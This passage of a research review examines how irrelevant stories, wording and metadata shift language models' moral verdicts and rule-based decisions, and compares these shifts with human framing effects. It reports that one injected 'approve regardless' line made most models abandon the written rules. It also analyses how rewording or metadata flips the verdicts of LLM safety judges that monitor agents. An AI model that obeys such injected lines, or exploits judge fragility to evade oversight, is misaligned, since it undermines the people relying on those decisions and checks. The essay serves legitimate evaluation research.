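Shaw and colleagues report in their abstract that distractors can shift moral judgments by more than 30%, even in unambiguous scenarios. For MoralChoice, that figure applies only to Llama 3.2 3B, whose score was 29.7 points lower in the table when an unpleasant story was added than when no text was added. But a neutral story about tangled hair lowered the same model's score by 20.5 points, and a story about a pleasant breakfast lowered it by slightly more. About two thirds of the drop therefore came from adding a story of any kind, and the unpleasant content accounts for the remaining 9.2 points.

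It is also doubtful that the first two thirds reflect a change in moral judgment. Like the marginal action likelihood, the score is 50% for a model that guesses or always answers "A". The stories average 941 characters, while a MoralChoice scenario is about a sentence long, so a small model may lose track of the question. Its score would then fall towards 50% even if it were no more willing to break rules. The study included no long text without a story, so it can't rule this out.

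The results for Qwen3 4B are better evidence that mood has an effect. Neutral stories did not lower its score on the clear scenarios, but it scored 12.7 points lower with unpleasant stories than with neutral ones. The same difference was 2.1 points for Gemma 3 4B and 0.9 for GPT-4.1.

Qwen's score may have dropped partly because the question "Which of the following would you do?" came right after a story about "you". Qwen may have treated it as a request to predict what that person would do. A bad mood is some evidence for such a prediction, even though it doesn't justify leaving an accident victim by the road. The researchers switched on reasoning for Qwen in 50 of the clear scenarios and read its traces. In one, the model speculated that trouble with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and that this might influence the decision. Reasoning nonetheless raised Qwen's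 score after unpleasant stories from 88.0% to 98.2%.

### Judging other people after an unpleasant story

The Norm Bank answers show that prediction can't be the whole explanation, because in that test the model judged whether someone else's action was wrong. Qwen3 4B's average probability of answering "wrong" was 16.9% after neutral stories and 33.1% after unpleasant ones. For Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 35.0% to 50.2%. These increases of 15 to 16 points are the study's strongest evidence that unpleasant text can make a small model harsher. Llama's probability rose by only 4 points.

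GPT-4.1 behaved differently, but the paper describes its results inconsistently. According to the text, it was the exception in that unpleasant stories had no significant effect on its "wrong" verdicts. But the table of test results shows significant increases after all three kinds of story, from 29.0% with no added text to 32.2% after pleasant stories, 32.8% after unpleasant ones and 35.5% after neutral ones. Mood can't explain this order, since the neutral stories had the largest effect. Each category had only ten stories, and the statistical tests accounted for differences between scenarios but not between stories. One or two unusual stories could therefore produce a statistically significant result that would not recur with ten new ones.

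On the forum posts, Shaw and colleagues emphasise that unpleasant stories made the verdict "everyone at fault" more likely. Gemma's probability of giving it rose from 0% to 7.1%, though neutral stories also raised it, to 2.7%. But Qwen3 4B showed a much larger change, becoming more lenient towards the narrator. Its probability of blaming the narrator alone fell from 48.5% without added text to 23.4% after pleasant stories, 22.1% after neutral ones and 12.4% after unpleasant ones. Llama 3.2 3B also became more lenient towards the narrator after every kind of story, most of all after the unpleasant ones. The general claim that unpleasant context makes models more disapproving does not hold for these two models on these posts.

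The 36-point drop in Qwen is far larger than any change in verdicts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found when they added trivial sentences to similar posts, but their sentences were much shorter and their models were bigger. A user would not notice the stories' influence from reading the explanations. A program scored the explanations for moral values such as care and fairness, and the scores did not change significantly after any kind of story.

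GPT-4.1 was again steadier. On the forum posts and the ambiguous scenarios, no kind of story significantly changed its answers compared with no added text. On the ambiguous scenarios, its answers after unpleasant stories differed from those after neutral ones by 1.7 points, a small but significant difference. On the clear scenarios, unpleasant stories lowered its score by 1.1 points compared with no added text.

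Images had even less effect. The researchers tested them on Gemma 3 4B and a version of Qwen3 4B that processes images, and the largest difference between unpleasant and neutral pictures was 1.6 points. This doesn't show that images matter less than text in general, because a photograph of garbage may be milder than a description of a drunk man pulling at your sleeve.

The researchers also told the models to ignore morally irrelevant circumstances, and they concluded that this does not help consistently. The gap between neutral and unpleasant stories shrank from 12.7 points to 2.8 for Qwen and from 9.2 to 8.0 for Llama, but grew slightly for Gemma.

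### Emotional stories in decisions under written rules

In the experiments above, the models had no rule that settled the case. Banks and hospitals usually have one, and applicants often tell a moving story that the rule treats as irrelevant. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether such stories influence a model that has to apply the rule. These are the same researchers who found that many models give inconsistent answers to "should" and "should not".

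They wrote nine cases, three each about university grade appeals, loans and emergency triage. One of the loan cases concerns an applicant who wants to refinance a mortgage. The rules require a credit score of at least 680, and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to deny the loan. Chun and Elkins then varied the prompt in three ways:

- In the emotional version, the applicant describes insecure housing and personal danger. The score is still 672, so the answer is still "deny".
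- The neutral version replaces the story with a passage about something like a botanical garden, within 10% of the same length. The answer is again "deny".
- In the evidence version, the score rises to 700 and the correct answer becomes "approve".

The third version is a check on the other two, since a model that denied every loan would fail it.

Each case had three levels of emotional intensity and two styles of writing, one eloquent and one in clipped fragments. Nine cases with 18 versions each make 162 prompts. Eight models answered them 20 times at temperature 0.7, which produced 16,564 valid answers. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

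The share of favourable decisions was 0.1 points lower with emotional stories than with neutral passages (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). Cohen's h was 0.003, which Chun and Elkins contrast with published human effects of 0.3 to 0.8. The most intense stories had no more influence than the mildest. Only Mistral 7B showed a statistically significant shift, of 2.6 points towards refusal. That result is uncertain because the model failed to give a valid answer more often with neutral passages than with emotional stories.

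Few reversals in opposite directions cancelled out in this net figure. Of 6,734 matched pairs of answers, 2.9% differed between the emotional and the neutral version. These flips split almost evenly, with 45% towards approval and 55% towards refusal, as random variation at temperature 0.7 would produce. Even if the stories caused every flip, the rate would be low.

### How far the near-zero result reaches

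When the evidence changed, the models gave the new correct answer in 82.2% of runs. The failures were concentrated in two of the grade appeals, where the pass rates were 44% and 55%. Both appeals depended on whether the student's documentation was good enough. In those two cases, stability under an emotional story is weak evidence that the models ignore irrelevant context, because they often failed to respond to real evidence as well. In four of the loan and triage cases, the pass rate was between 97% and 100%, which makes the near-zero effect of the story convincing. The result also held for thresholds that are unlikely to have appeared in the training data, such as a required credit score of 723.

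Chun and Elkins varied the instruction to test whether the models disregarded the stories only because the prompts told them to. In one version they labelled the story inadmissible and told the model to ignore it, in another they called it "additional context" and told the model to follow the facts and rules, and in a third they called it an "applicant statement" and gave no further instructions. The shifts were −0.4, −1.1 and +1.0 points respectively, none distinguishable from zero.

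But under the rules in all of these versions, personal stories were still inadmissible. A second test removed that clause and moved the story from a separate block into the list of facts. With both changes, emotional stories raised favourable decisions by 2.4 points. The researchers describe this as practically negligible because it is below the 3-point limit they had set in advance, but the confidence interval runs from −1.1 to +5.8 points, so the effect could be about twice that limit. This test also built on the prompt with the explicit instruction to ignore the story, so it may never have removed every safeguard at once.

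In all of DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces with an emotional story, the model mentioned the story and dismissed it as irrelevant before applying the rules. A trace doesn't reliably record everything that influences an answer, but the model's decisions here agree with the traces.

Three other cases had no certain answer. Emotional stories shifted decisions in these cases by 2.3 points on average, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.1. When the model had to decide whether a student had made "substantial progress", the shift was 8.2 points, and the interval only just included zero (−1.5 to +17.9). Chun and Elkins rightly treat this as a reason to run a larger experiment rather than as a finding.

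They also added five immigration cases, on rules such as the filing deadline for asylum and the time an applicant for citizenship must have spent in the country. Immigration law often makes exceptions for people in exceptional circumstances, so a harrowing story may be legally relevant as well as emotional. The researchers therefore excluded the rules where such a story could most plausibly change the legal analysis. In the remaining cases, emotional stories raised favourable decisions by 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.1. Decisions shifted by 2.1 points in the citizenship case but not at all in the asylum case, which had stories of torture. Llama 3 8B's decisions shifted most, by 6.1 points across the five cases.

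The overall shift is statistically detectable but tiny. It also doesn't show that immigration cases are more sensitive than the others, because a shift of 0.8 points lies well inside the confidence interval for the original nine cases. A low rate of favourable decisions after a hardship story does not by itself prove that a model is unaffected by emotion, because the model may rarely grant exceptions, even on good grounds.

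But when the researchers preceded the rules with a single line telling the model to approve regardless, the share of approvals rose from 33.8% to 84.8%. Seven of the eight models largely complied, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost unaffected. Most of the models therefore disregarded a story about the applicant's troubles but followed an irrelevant sentence written as an instruction.

Chun and Elkins also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write more persuasive stories, some of which included hints of evidence or appeals to authority. The net shift was 0.6 points, with a wide interval from −3.6 to +4.8. They report a flip rate of 43% for these stories, compared with 2.9% in the main experiment. With approvals at about 34%, two answers picked at random from different cases would disagree about 45% of the time (2 × 0.34 × 0.66). That is close to the reported rate, so the pairs may have been matched incorrectly.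 Until someone explains the high flip rate, the test adds little to the main result.

### Metadata in a safety policy

Some written rules leave more room for judgment than a credit score does. Developers increasingly use one language model to judge whether another has behaved safely. The judge reads a policy and a record of what an AI agent did, such as the messages it sent and the tools it used, and answers "safe" or "unsafe". In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) kept the record fixed and changed the policy. In one test they added irrelevant metadata, such as a version number, a review date and a field for the evaluator's ID. In others they reworded the policy without changing its content, or replaced a strict version with a lenient one.

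In the metadata test, four models each judged 200 records at temperature 0. Repeated runs still disagreed at that setting, so the researchers ran each unaltered prompt three times and calculated how often two runs gave different verdicts. The columns on rewording show only flips above this noise floor, while the other flip rates are not adjusted for it. The researchers later added a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but report no metadata result for it.

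| Judge | Noise floor | Flips after metadata | Of these, to "unsafe" / to "safe" | Excess flips, all equivalent rewordings | Excess flips, exceptions moved to the front | Flips, strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 10.5% | 16 / 5 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 7 / 0 | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9 / 1 | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
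| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 2.5% | 3 / 2 | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | not reported | not reported | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Adding metadata flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, but the researchers did not subtract the noise floor. Subtracting it leaves 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, 2.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 for Gemini 3 Flash and none for DeepSeek-V3.2. This correction is rough and may be too large. Elsewhere, the researchers compare each new verdict with the majority of the three original runs, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did. If they did so here, the flips caused by noise alone would be between 50% and 100% of the floor. The floor for GPT-5.4-mini also comes from a larger pool of 500 records, including 200 from a second benchmark on which its verdicts were noisier.

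The direction of the flips is more informative than their number. Of the 43 flips across the four judges, 35 went from "safe" to "unsafe". Even DeepSeek-V3.2, whose flip rate equals its noise floor, changed nine verdicts to "unsafe" and only one to "safe". Noise alone would rarely be so one-sided, though ten flips is a small sample. Weng and colleagues suggest that version numbers and audit notes make a policy look more formal and therefore stricter. Nobody has tested that explanation, but if it is right, casual additions such as a joke in the margin should not have the same effect.

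### Reworded policies and changed standards

To make sure their rewordings were equivalent, Weng and colleagues had three people compare each version with the original on six points, including how strong the obligation is, which exceptions apply and what the judge should do when in doubt. A rewording counted as equivalent only if all three agreed on all six. For the four smaller judges, the excess flip rate was between 1.1% and 7.6%, and for GPT-5.4-mini it was too small to distinguish from zero. Gemini's 7.6% excludes the many times it gave no readable verdict.

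Moving exceptions from the middle of a sentence to the front of the policy had the largest effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. For example, a rule against sharing private information without authorisation became a statement that sharing is acceptable with authorisation and a violation without it, which means the same thing but puts the exception first.

Another printed example is less clearly equivalent. It replaces "authorization" with "consent" and "private information" with "confidential data". An employer or a court can authorise disclosure without the consent of the person concerned, so a judge could have good reason to decide differently. Even a unanimous panel can miss such a difference, so some of the flips may be reasonable.

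In one record, an agent republished material from a public health website. Human reviewers had labelled this safe under both a strict and a lenient standard, and DeepSeek-V3.2 called it safe in all three original runs. After some words were replaced with synonyms, the model called it unsafe because the agent had not checked that it was authorised to use copyrighted content, although the policy had never mentioned copyright. It also called the conduct unsafe after the policy's exceptions were moved to the front.

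The judges that Weng and colleagues tested respond much more to a policy's content than to its wording, but wording still affects more verdicts than an evaluator should accept. Replacing the strict policy with the lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and all but one of these flips went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. The largest excess for any single type of equivalent rewording was 10.4%, in Gemini 3 Flash, less than a third of that model's reaction to the lenient policy. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength".

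GPT-5.6 Sol did not flip more often after equivalent rewordings than after plain repetition. The study still rates it "fragile", only because 31% of all its flips happened on clear cases after an equivalent rewording. That share is not corrected for noise, so many or all of these flips could have occurred without the rewording. The high noise floor of 6.3% is a separate problem from sensitivity to wording.

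The ranking of the judges changed under another policy on the same subject. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess of the four smaller judges under the first policy but the highest under the second (6.1%), while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.5%. A hospital that wants to know whether a model applies the hospital's reporting rule consistently would therefore have to test that model with that rule.

### What could reconcile the three results

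Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Chun and Elkins compared emotional text with neutral text, so they would not have detected an effect common to both. The 30% figure from Shaw and colleagues comes from comparing unpleasant text with no added text. When both studies use neutral text as the baseline, their results are close: the difference is 0.9 points for GPT-4.1 on clear moral choices and 0.1 points for decisions under rules. The choice of comparison does not explain why Qwen3 4B shifted by 12.7 points on clear moral choices and by 16 on Norm Bank, or why metadata affected safety verdicts at all.

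Explicit criteria are a plausible explanation. To decide the mortgage case, a model only has to notice that 672 is less than 680, and no story can alter that comparison. The question "Is this action wrong?" comes with no such test. The safety judges had written criteria too, but these included phrases that need interpretation, such as "clearly unethical", and the judges' verdicts were less stable. So a rule may keep verdicts stable only if it settles the case. The 8-point shift in the "substantial progress" appeal fits this idea but is too uncertain to confirm it. A direct test would put the same case to a model twice, once with a decisive rule and once without. The nurse's case would suit this test because "Does the rule require a report?" and "Is it permissible to keep quiet?" concern the same events, and a researcher could add the same irrelevant story to both.

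A related explanation is that a small push should reverse a verdict only when the model is close to the threshold, meaning that it leans only weakly towards that verdict. The numbers in a case can be close even when the decision is clear, as when a score of 672 is compared with 680. Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Metadata flipped 14.0% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on records where human labels conflicted and 9.3% where they agreed, though the first figure is based on only seven flips. Unpleasant stories also moved GPT-4.1 slightly more in ambiguous scenarios than in clear ones.

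The small models' results contradict the idea that irrelevant text mainly affects ambiguous cases. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered Qwen3 4B's score by 12.7 points in the clear scenarios and 5.5 in the ambiguous ones. Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern. This may be because its score in the ambiguous scenarios was already near 50%, which left little room for confusion to lower it, but that doesn't explain Qwen's result. Users of very small models therefore can't assume that clear cases are safe from irrelevant text.

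Model size probably matters, but the studies don't isolate its effect. GPT-4.1 was much steadier than the three small models in the experiment with stories, and GPT-5.6 Sol was steadier than the smaller judges under reworded policies. Within families of small models, the pattern is irregular. On clear scenarios, the gap between neutral and unpleasant stories fell from 13.7 points for Gemma 3 1B to 2.1 for the 4B version, but rose from 3.0 points for Qwen3 1.7B to 12.7 for the 4B version. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B hardly reacted to emotional stories when they had clear rules to apply, so even fairly small models can be steady on some tasks. However, these two models are about twice the size of the models that shifted most, and none of the three studies gave the same small model both kinds of task.

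The added texts also differed in subject. The stories in the first experiment gave the model itself an unpleasant experience, those in the second described the person who would benefit from a favourable decision, and the metadata was about the policy. A model might dismiss an applicant's hardship as special pleading but still match the tone of a story about "you", or treat a version number as a sign of authority. The line telling models to approve every request suggests that text has more influence when it resembles an instruction, but it was a command rather than a distractor, so it doesn't establish this for metadata. A better test would swap the texts between experiments, putting the drunk man at the station in the mortgage file and the applicant's hardship in an open moral dilemma.

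## Comparing the variation with human framing effects

People also change their moral judgments when the wording of a case or the order of several cases changes. A model that reverses its verdict after such a change may therefore have an ordinary human weakness, an exaggerated form of one, or a fault that people don't share. To tell these apart, researchers need to ask people and models the same questions and measure the change in the same way, which few have done.

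### How wording and order affect people

In an early experiment on wording, *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996) asked people to resolve dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half of the participants read a version that described the choice as killing, and half read a version with identical outcomes that described it as saving. In the trolley problem, people agreed more readily to pull the lever when the wording stressed saving the five than when it stressed killing the one.

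Other experiments kept the wording the same and changed the order of the cases. In a story by the psychologists Haidt and Baron, Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda. He knows that a third of the cars from that year break down at 50,000 miles, but he tells the buyer, Kathy, that the defect affected the 1983 model. Participants judged the lie three times, with Nick and Kathy as strangers, acquaintances and friends. The share who rated the lie as worse between friends than between strangers was 88% when the strangers came first and 66% when the friends came first.

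Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from these effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They then tried to eliminate the effects in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, which recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two trolley cases in random order, then two problems like the disease problem, one worded in lives saved and the other in deaths. Half had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

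Order and wording both had substantial effects on the philosophers' judgments, no smaller than on those of the other academics. The fifteen-second delay did not reduce the effects, but that is a short time for reflection, although participants could take longer. The effects were also no smaller among participants who knew the trolley problem, said they already had a stable opinion, or claimed expertise on these issues. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger, which pooled many framing experiments and found no significant difference in the size of the effect between groups of participants.

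These order effects differ from the ones researchers have mostly measured in models. The people judged the cases one after another, so their first answer could influence their second. Most of the model experiments changed the order of the answer options within a single question and sent each question as a new request, so no earlier case could influence the verdict. We can therefore infer little about the size of one effect from the size of the other.

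### Why a small shift can hide many reversals

The Mazda result can support two very different claims about how reliable people are. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that moral intuitions are unreliable if they are subject to framing effects, and so need independent support. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) replied that a framing effect may be too weak to matter, because a judgment is unreliable only if there is a high enough chance that the person would have judged differently under the other frame. She estimates this chance by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. For the Mazda story, this gives a 22% chance, leaving a 78% chance that the order made no difference to a given person.

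Her estimate assumes that everyone who switches does so in the same direction. The published percentages can't confirm this, because each participant saw only one order. Suppose that 60% of people call an act permissible under one wording and 50% under another. At least two kinds of group would produce these figures:

| | Switch to "not permissible" | Switch to "permissible" | Shift of the whole group | People who switch |
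|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who switches goes the same way | 10% | 0% | 10 points | 10% |
| People switch in both directions | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 50% |

The group shift is the difference between the two kinds of switch, and the flip rate is their sum. If a share p of people give an answer under one wording and a share q give it under the other, the proportion who would switch is

at least |p − q|, and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

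For the Mazda story, the proportion lies between 22% and 46%. For the disease problem, where 72% chose the sure option under one wording and 22% under the other, it lies between 50% and 94%. Demaree-Cotton reports the lower end of such ranges. That may be close to the truth if a frame pushes everyone in the same direction, but whether it does is an assumption.

Experiments on people usually report the group shift, while many experiments on models report the flip rate. Comparing the two directly makes models look less stable than people even if they aren't. The two measures differed widely within Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's forum study, where adding a claim of innocence to a post flipped 11% of verdicts but raised the share that put the narrator alone at fault by only 1.9 points.

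Random variation widens the gap further because it raises a model's flip rate without shifting its average verdict. People probably vary between occasions too, and that variation also cancels out when an experimenter compares two large groups.

A flip rate can still give a minimum error rate. If the wording is irrelevant and a person or model would give opposite verdicts under the two versions, one of those verdicts must be wrong. The error rate is therefore at least half the flip rate if both versions are equally common. A flip rate of 22% would mean that at least 11% of judgments are wrong, and a rate of 46% would mean at least 23%. Both minimums are below 45%, Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an error rate too high for a justified belief.

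### The same dilemmas for people and models

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) make the fullest direct comparison in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They compared people and models on the same dilemmas in three studies and looked for the source of the differences in a fourth. The models either gave advice or imitated a participant in an experiment.

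Study 1 gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four models. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. On these, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did. The other 13 set the greater good against a moral rule, such as those about assisted suicide and whistleblowing. On these, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

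According to Dolan, the models preferred inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. So rule-following doesn't explain the result, even though it would often lead a model to choose inaction, because many rules forbid an act.

In Study 2, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". If someone is on an important call and their roommate needs help, "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting?" present the same choice. Answering "no" to both means recommending staying the first time and leaving the second. The study, which included 474 people for comparison, confirmed that the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models, unlike the people, also favoured "no", so their recommendation could change when the question was reversed.

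An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports 490 participants in Study 2 and identifies GPT-4o as the exception among the models. Whether GPT-4o is an exception may depend on the dilemmas. Study 3, which used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit and had 491 participants, found the same two biases. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, changing the direction of the question moved people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. GPT-4o was one of the four, so it was at least twice as sensitive to the change as people were on these dilemmas.

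These figures are unusually easy to interpret because people and models answered the same questions and both results are group shifts. However, the questions in each pair may not have been exact opposites. According to 404 Media, one version asked whether the narrator was at fault for doing something, and the other asked whether the narrator was at fault for not doing it. Someone who thinks both choices are acceptable can consistently answer "no" to both. People shifted by less than 5 points on the same pairs, so few seem to have taken that view, but the models may have taken it more often.

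The preference for inaction is harder to count as a fault. Many ethical theories hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a model that prefers inaction more than most people do may be stricter about that distinction. It may also be more altruistic than people only when altruism requires no action. 404 Media reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. The article's example is someone who hates a job that helps many people, with the question worded as either "Do you quit?" or "Do you stay?" But staying is the altruistic choice under both wordings, so the example changes the question without changing what altruism requires. If the figures instead compare different dilemmas, differences in what was at stake may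 explain part of the gap.

### Evidence that fine-tuning produced the biases

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it to behave as a helpful chatbot. In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without this fine-tuning. Dolan describes three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chatbot version, and Centaur, which was instead trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no".

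The researchers conclude that fine-tuning for chatbot use probably caused the biases. Their comparison holds the underlying model fixed, which makes it much stronger than a comparison between companies, but it covers only one family of models. A pretrained model that answered at random would also show no bias, so the lack of bias is informative only if the model's answers depended on the content of the dilemmas. Centaur is the better control because it was fine-tuned on records of human choices. It did not show the biases, which suggests that the type of fine-tuning matters.

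Chatbot fine-tuning also doesn't always produce a preference for "no". Huang's experiment, which took some of its dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials, used only commercial chat models, and they responded very differently when the question changed from approving of an action to opposing it. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 points more likely to choose an option when the answer for it was "no" than when it was "yes". The gap was 74 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Huang notes that both figures are based on fewer readable answers than planned. The gap was 1 point for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes".

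Huang attributed 70 points of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 91-point gap to the word "no" and 21 to its position in the list. When the answers had neutral labels, the model showed almost no preference for rejecting proposals. Its repeated "no" answers therefore mostly reflected a preference for the word, though an observer might mistake them for caution or disapproval. With reasoning switched on, the gap fell by 70 points.

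*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Acquiescence bias is the tendency of people in surveys to agree with whatever a question proposes. The models in this study instead favoured "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing the neutral answers "A" and "B" with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. These were older models, and Oh and Demberg found that neutral labels can introduce a bias of their own. Still, the shift towards "no" is the opposite of what survey researchers would expect from people.

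The idea of checking models for survey participants' response habits predates these experiments. Huang lists *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, a 2024 case study in survey design by Tjuatja and colleagues, among the papers showing that answers change with wording, order and labels that carry no logical content.

### Choosing a fair human benchmark

Chun and Elkins compared the near-zero effect of emotional stories with earlier effects in humans, which had a Cohen's h of 0.3 to 0.8. Whether that range is fair depends on the task. The table converts several of the results above to Cohen's h. For the yes-or-no questions, h is calculated as if answers were centred on 50%, which gives the smallest possible h for a given percentage-point gap.

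| Comparison | Who answered | Shares, or the gap between them | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, lives saved or lost | People, 1981 | 72% and 22% | 1.05 |
| Lie about the Mazda, two orders of the cases | People | 88% and 66% | 0.54 |
| Gains or losses, at most one information card | Students | 69% and 49% | 0.41 |
| Everyday dilemmas, question reversed | People | 4.6 points | 0.09 |
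| Everyday dilemmas, question reversed | Four models | 9.8 to 33.7 points | 0.20 to 0.69 |
| Gains or losses, no information cards | Six models | 27 to 79 points | 0.81 to 1.87 |

The four human values differ by a factor of more than ten, and two of them lie outside the range of 0.3 to 0.8, so there is no single size of human framing effect against which to judge a model. A model with an h of 0.6 would look steadier than people if the benchmark were the disease problem, but far less stable than people if it were the reversed question.

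The benchmark for emotional stories is also weak because it comes from other tasks. Nobody knows how often people would approve the loan in the mortgage case if they read a moving story but had the rule in front of them and were told that personal circumstances don't count. Trained loan officers might refuse it almost every time. The experiment is good evidence that the models followed a clear rule, but it doesn't show that they followed it more consistently than people would.

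Gain and loss wording allows a closer comparison because the models' problems had the same structure as the original. When answering immediately, five of the six models had a larger h than the 1981 participants. This is partly because h magnifies differences near 100%, and several of the models' answers under gain wording were in that range. The problems also differed in subject, since only one of the models' four concerned a disease, as the original did.

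Some studies describe a change in the case as a change of framing, so comparing their results with wording effects is misleading. *A moral Turing test* collected answers from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models, and reports that the models reproduced "the moral framing effect". The two framings are pushing a man off a footbridge and diverting a trolley. These are different acts, and many people think the difference matters morally. If a model judges them differently, its answers match most people's judgments of the two cases, but they don't show how it would respond if one case were described differently.

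In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) compared human verdicts with those of ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, using 12 scenarios that earlier researchers had put to 1,675 Iranian speakers of Persian. Both models favoured the greater good in some scenarios and a moral rule in others, so neither had a fixed preference. The researchers did not reword the scenarios, so we can't tell from their results whether a model's verdict on one scenario is more or less sensitive to wording than a person's.

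### Do repeated runs resemble one person or many?

Researchers often compare a model with a group of people by treating each run of the model as if it were another participant. The results sometimes look plausible. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, GPT-4o received 1,000 requests for advice on the trolley problem. It advised pulling the lever in 41.5% of its replies and not pulling it in 30.7%. Most of the other replies avoided a clear answer. A divided public might answer in similar proportions.

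On the same problem, however, the reasoning model o1-mini answered "yes" in 99.2% of its replies and "no" in none. GPT-4o never advised pushing the man in the footbridge version. A thousand people would be very unlikely to agree so completely on contested dilemmas. Whether the answers are mixed or nearly unanimous, they come from a single trained model whose next word is sometimes uncertain and sometimes not.

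Wasson and colleagues offer a more exact test. They asked what kind of decision-maker could have produced their models' choices between violations of seven moral principles, and compared three possibilities across 60 sets of choices:

- A decision-maker with one ranking of the principles who follows it at least half the time on every pair. This fitted 36 sets.
- A decision-maker with one ranking who follows it at least nine times in ten on every pair. This fitted 8 sets.
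- A mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself, with one drawn at random for every choice. This fitted 13 sets.

The mixture can describe a population of people who disagree with one another but are individually consistent, or one person whose priorities vary with mood or circumstances. The mixture's conditions are hard to satisfy. Suppose that 90% of people think cruelty is worse than cheating, and 90% think cheating is worse than disloyalty. If each person is consistent, anyone who thinks disloyalty is worse than cruelty must be in the minority on at least one of those two questions. At most 20% of people can therefore hold that view, so at least 80% must think cruelty is worse than disloyalty. If a model matched the 90% figures but judged cruelty worse than disloyalty only 60% of the time, its answers could still fit a single loosely followed ranking, but they could not come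 from a sample of consistent people.

A single ranking with frequent departures from it was the best of the three descriptions of the models' choices, but it failed in 24 sets. In most sets, the choices fitted neither a person with firm priorities nor a population of consistent people. GPT-5.2 came closest to a person with firm priorities, following one ranking at least nine times in ten in 6 of its 12 sets. Wasson and colleagues adapted their method from earlier research on people, which found that human moral judgments do fit consistent rankings. The comparison is somewhat uneven because researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from repeated trials and can attribute small violations to chance, whereas they can read a model's probabilities directly from its first word. The models' reasoning was switched off, so the result may not hold for models that reason.

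When the order of the cases shifts a group of people's judgments by 22 points, many members would still give the same judgment in either order, and a committee drawn from the group could correct some of the others. But if a wording pushes a model towards "not permissible", a majority vote among ten runs of that model will not remove the effect, because the wording pushes every run in the same direction.

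### Where models vary more than people, and where less

Only two of the comparisons below put the same material to people and models. The figures are group shifts in percentage points.

| Change | People | Models | Same material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a yes-or-no question | 4.6 | 9.8 to 33.7 | Yes |
| Added consequences, suffering or closeness | 8 to 12 | Mostly 5 to 15 | In part: people saw 20 of the scenarios |
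| Gains reworded as losses | 50 | 27 to 79, answering immediately | No |
| Order of successive cases | 22 in the Mazda story | No matching test | No |
| Emotional story under a decisive rule | No matching test | 0.1 | No |

The best evidence that models vary more than people comes from reversed questions. Cheung and colleagues found direct evidence of this in the models they tested. Huang found gaps of 74 and 91 points in two Claude 4.5 models, which suggests that the problem continued in later systems, although Huang tested no people. But the problem no longer applies to models in general, since GPT-5.4-mini's answers hardly changed when the question was reversed.

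The added reasons that Sauter and Schirmer tested shifted models and people by similar amounts on average. Closeness is the clearest case in which some models shifted less than people. It shifted people by 12.2 points and, on the larger set of scenarios, GPT-5.1 by 4.7.

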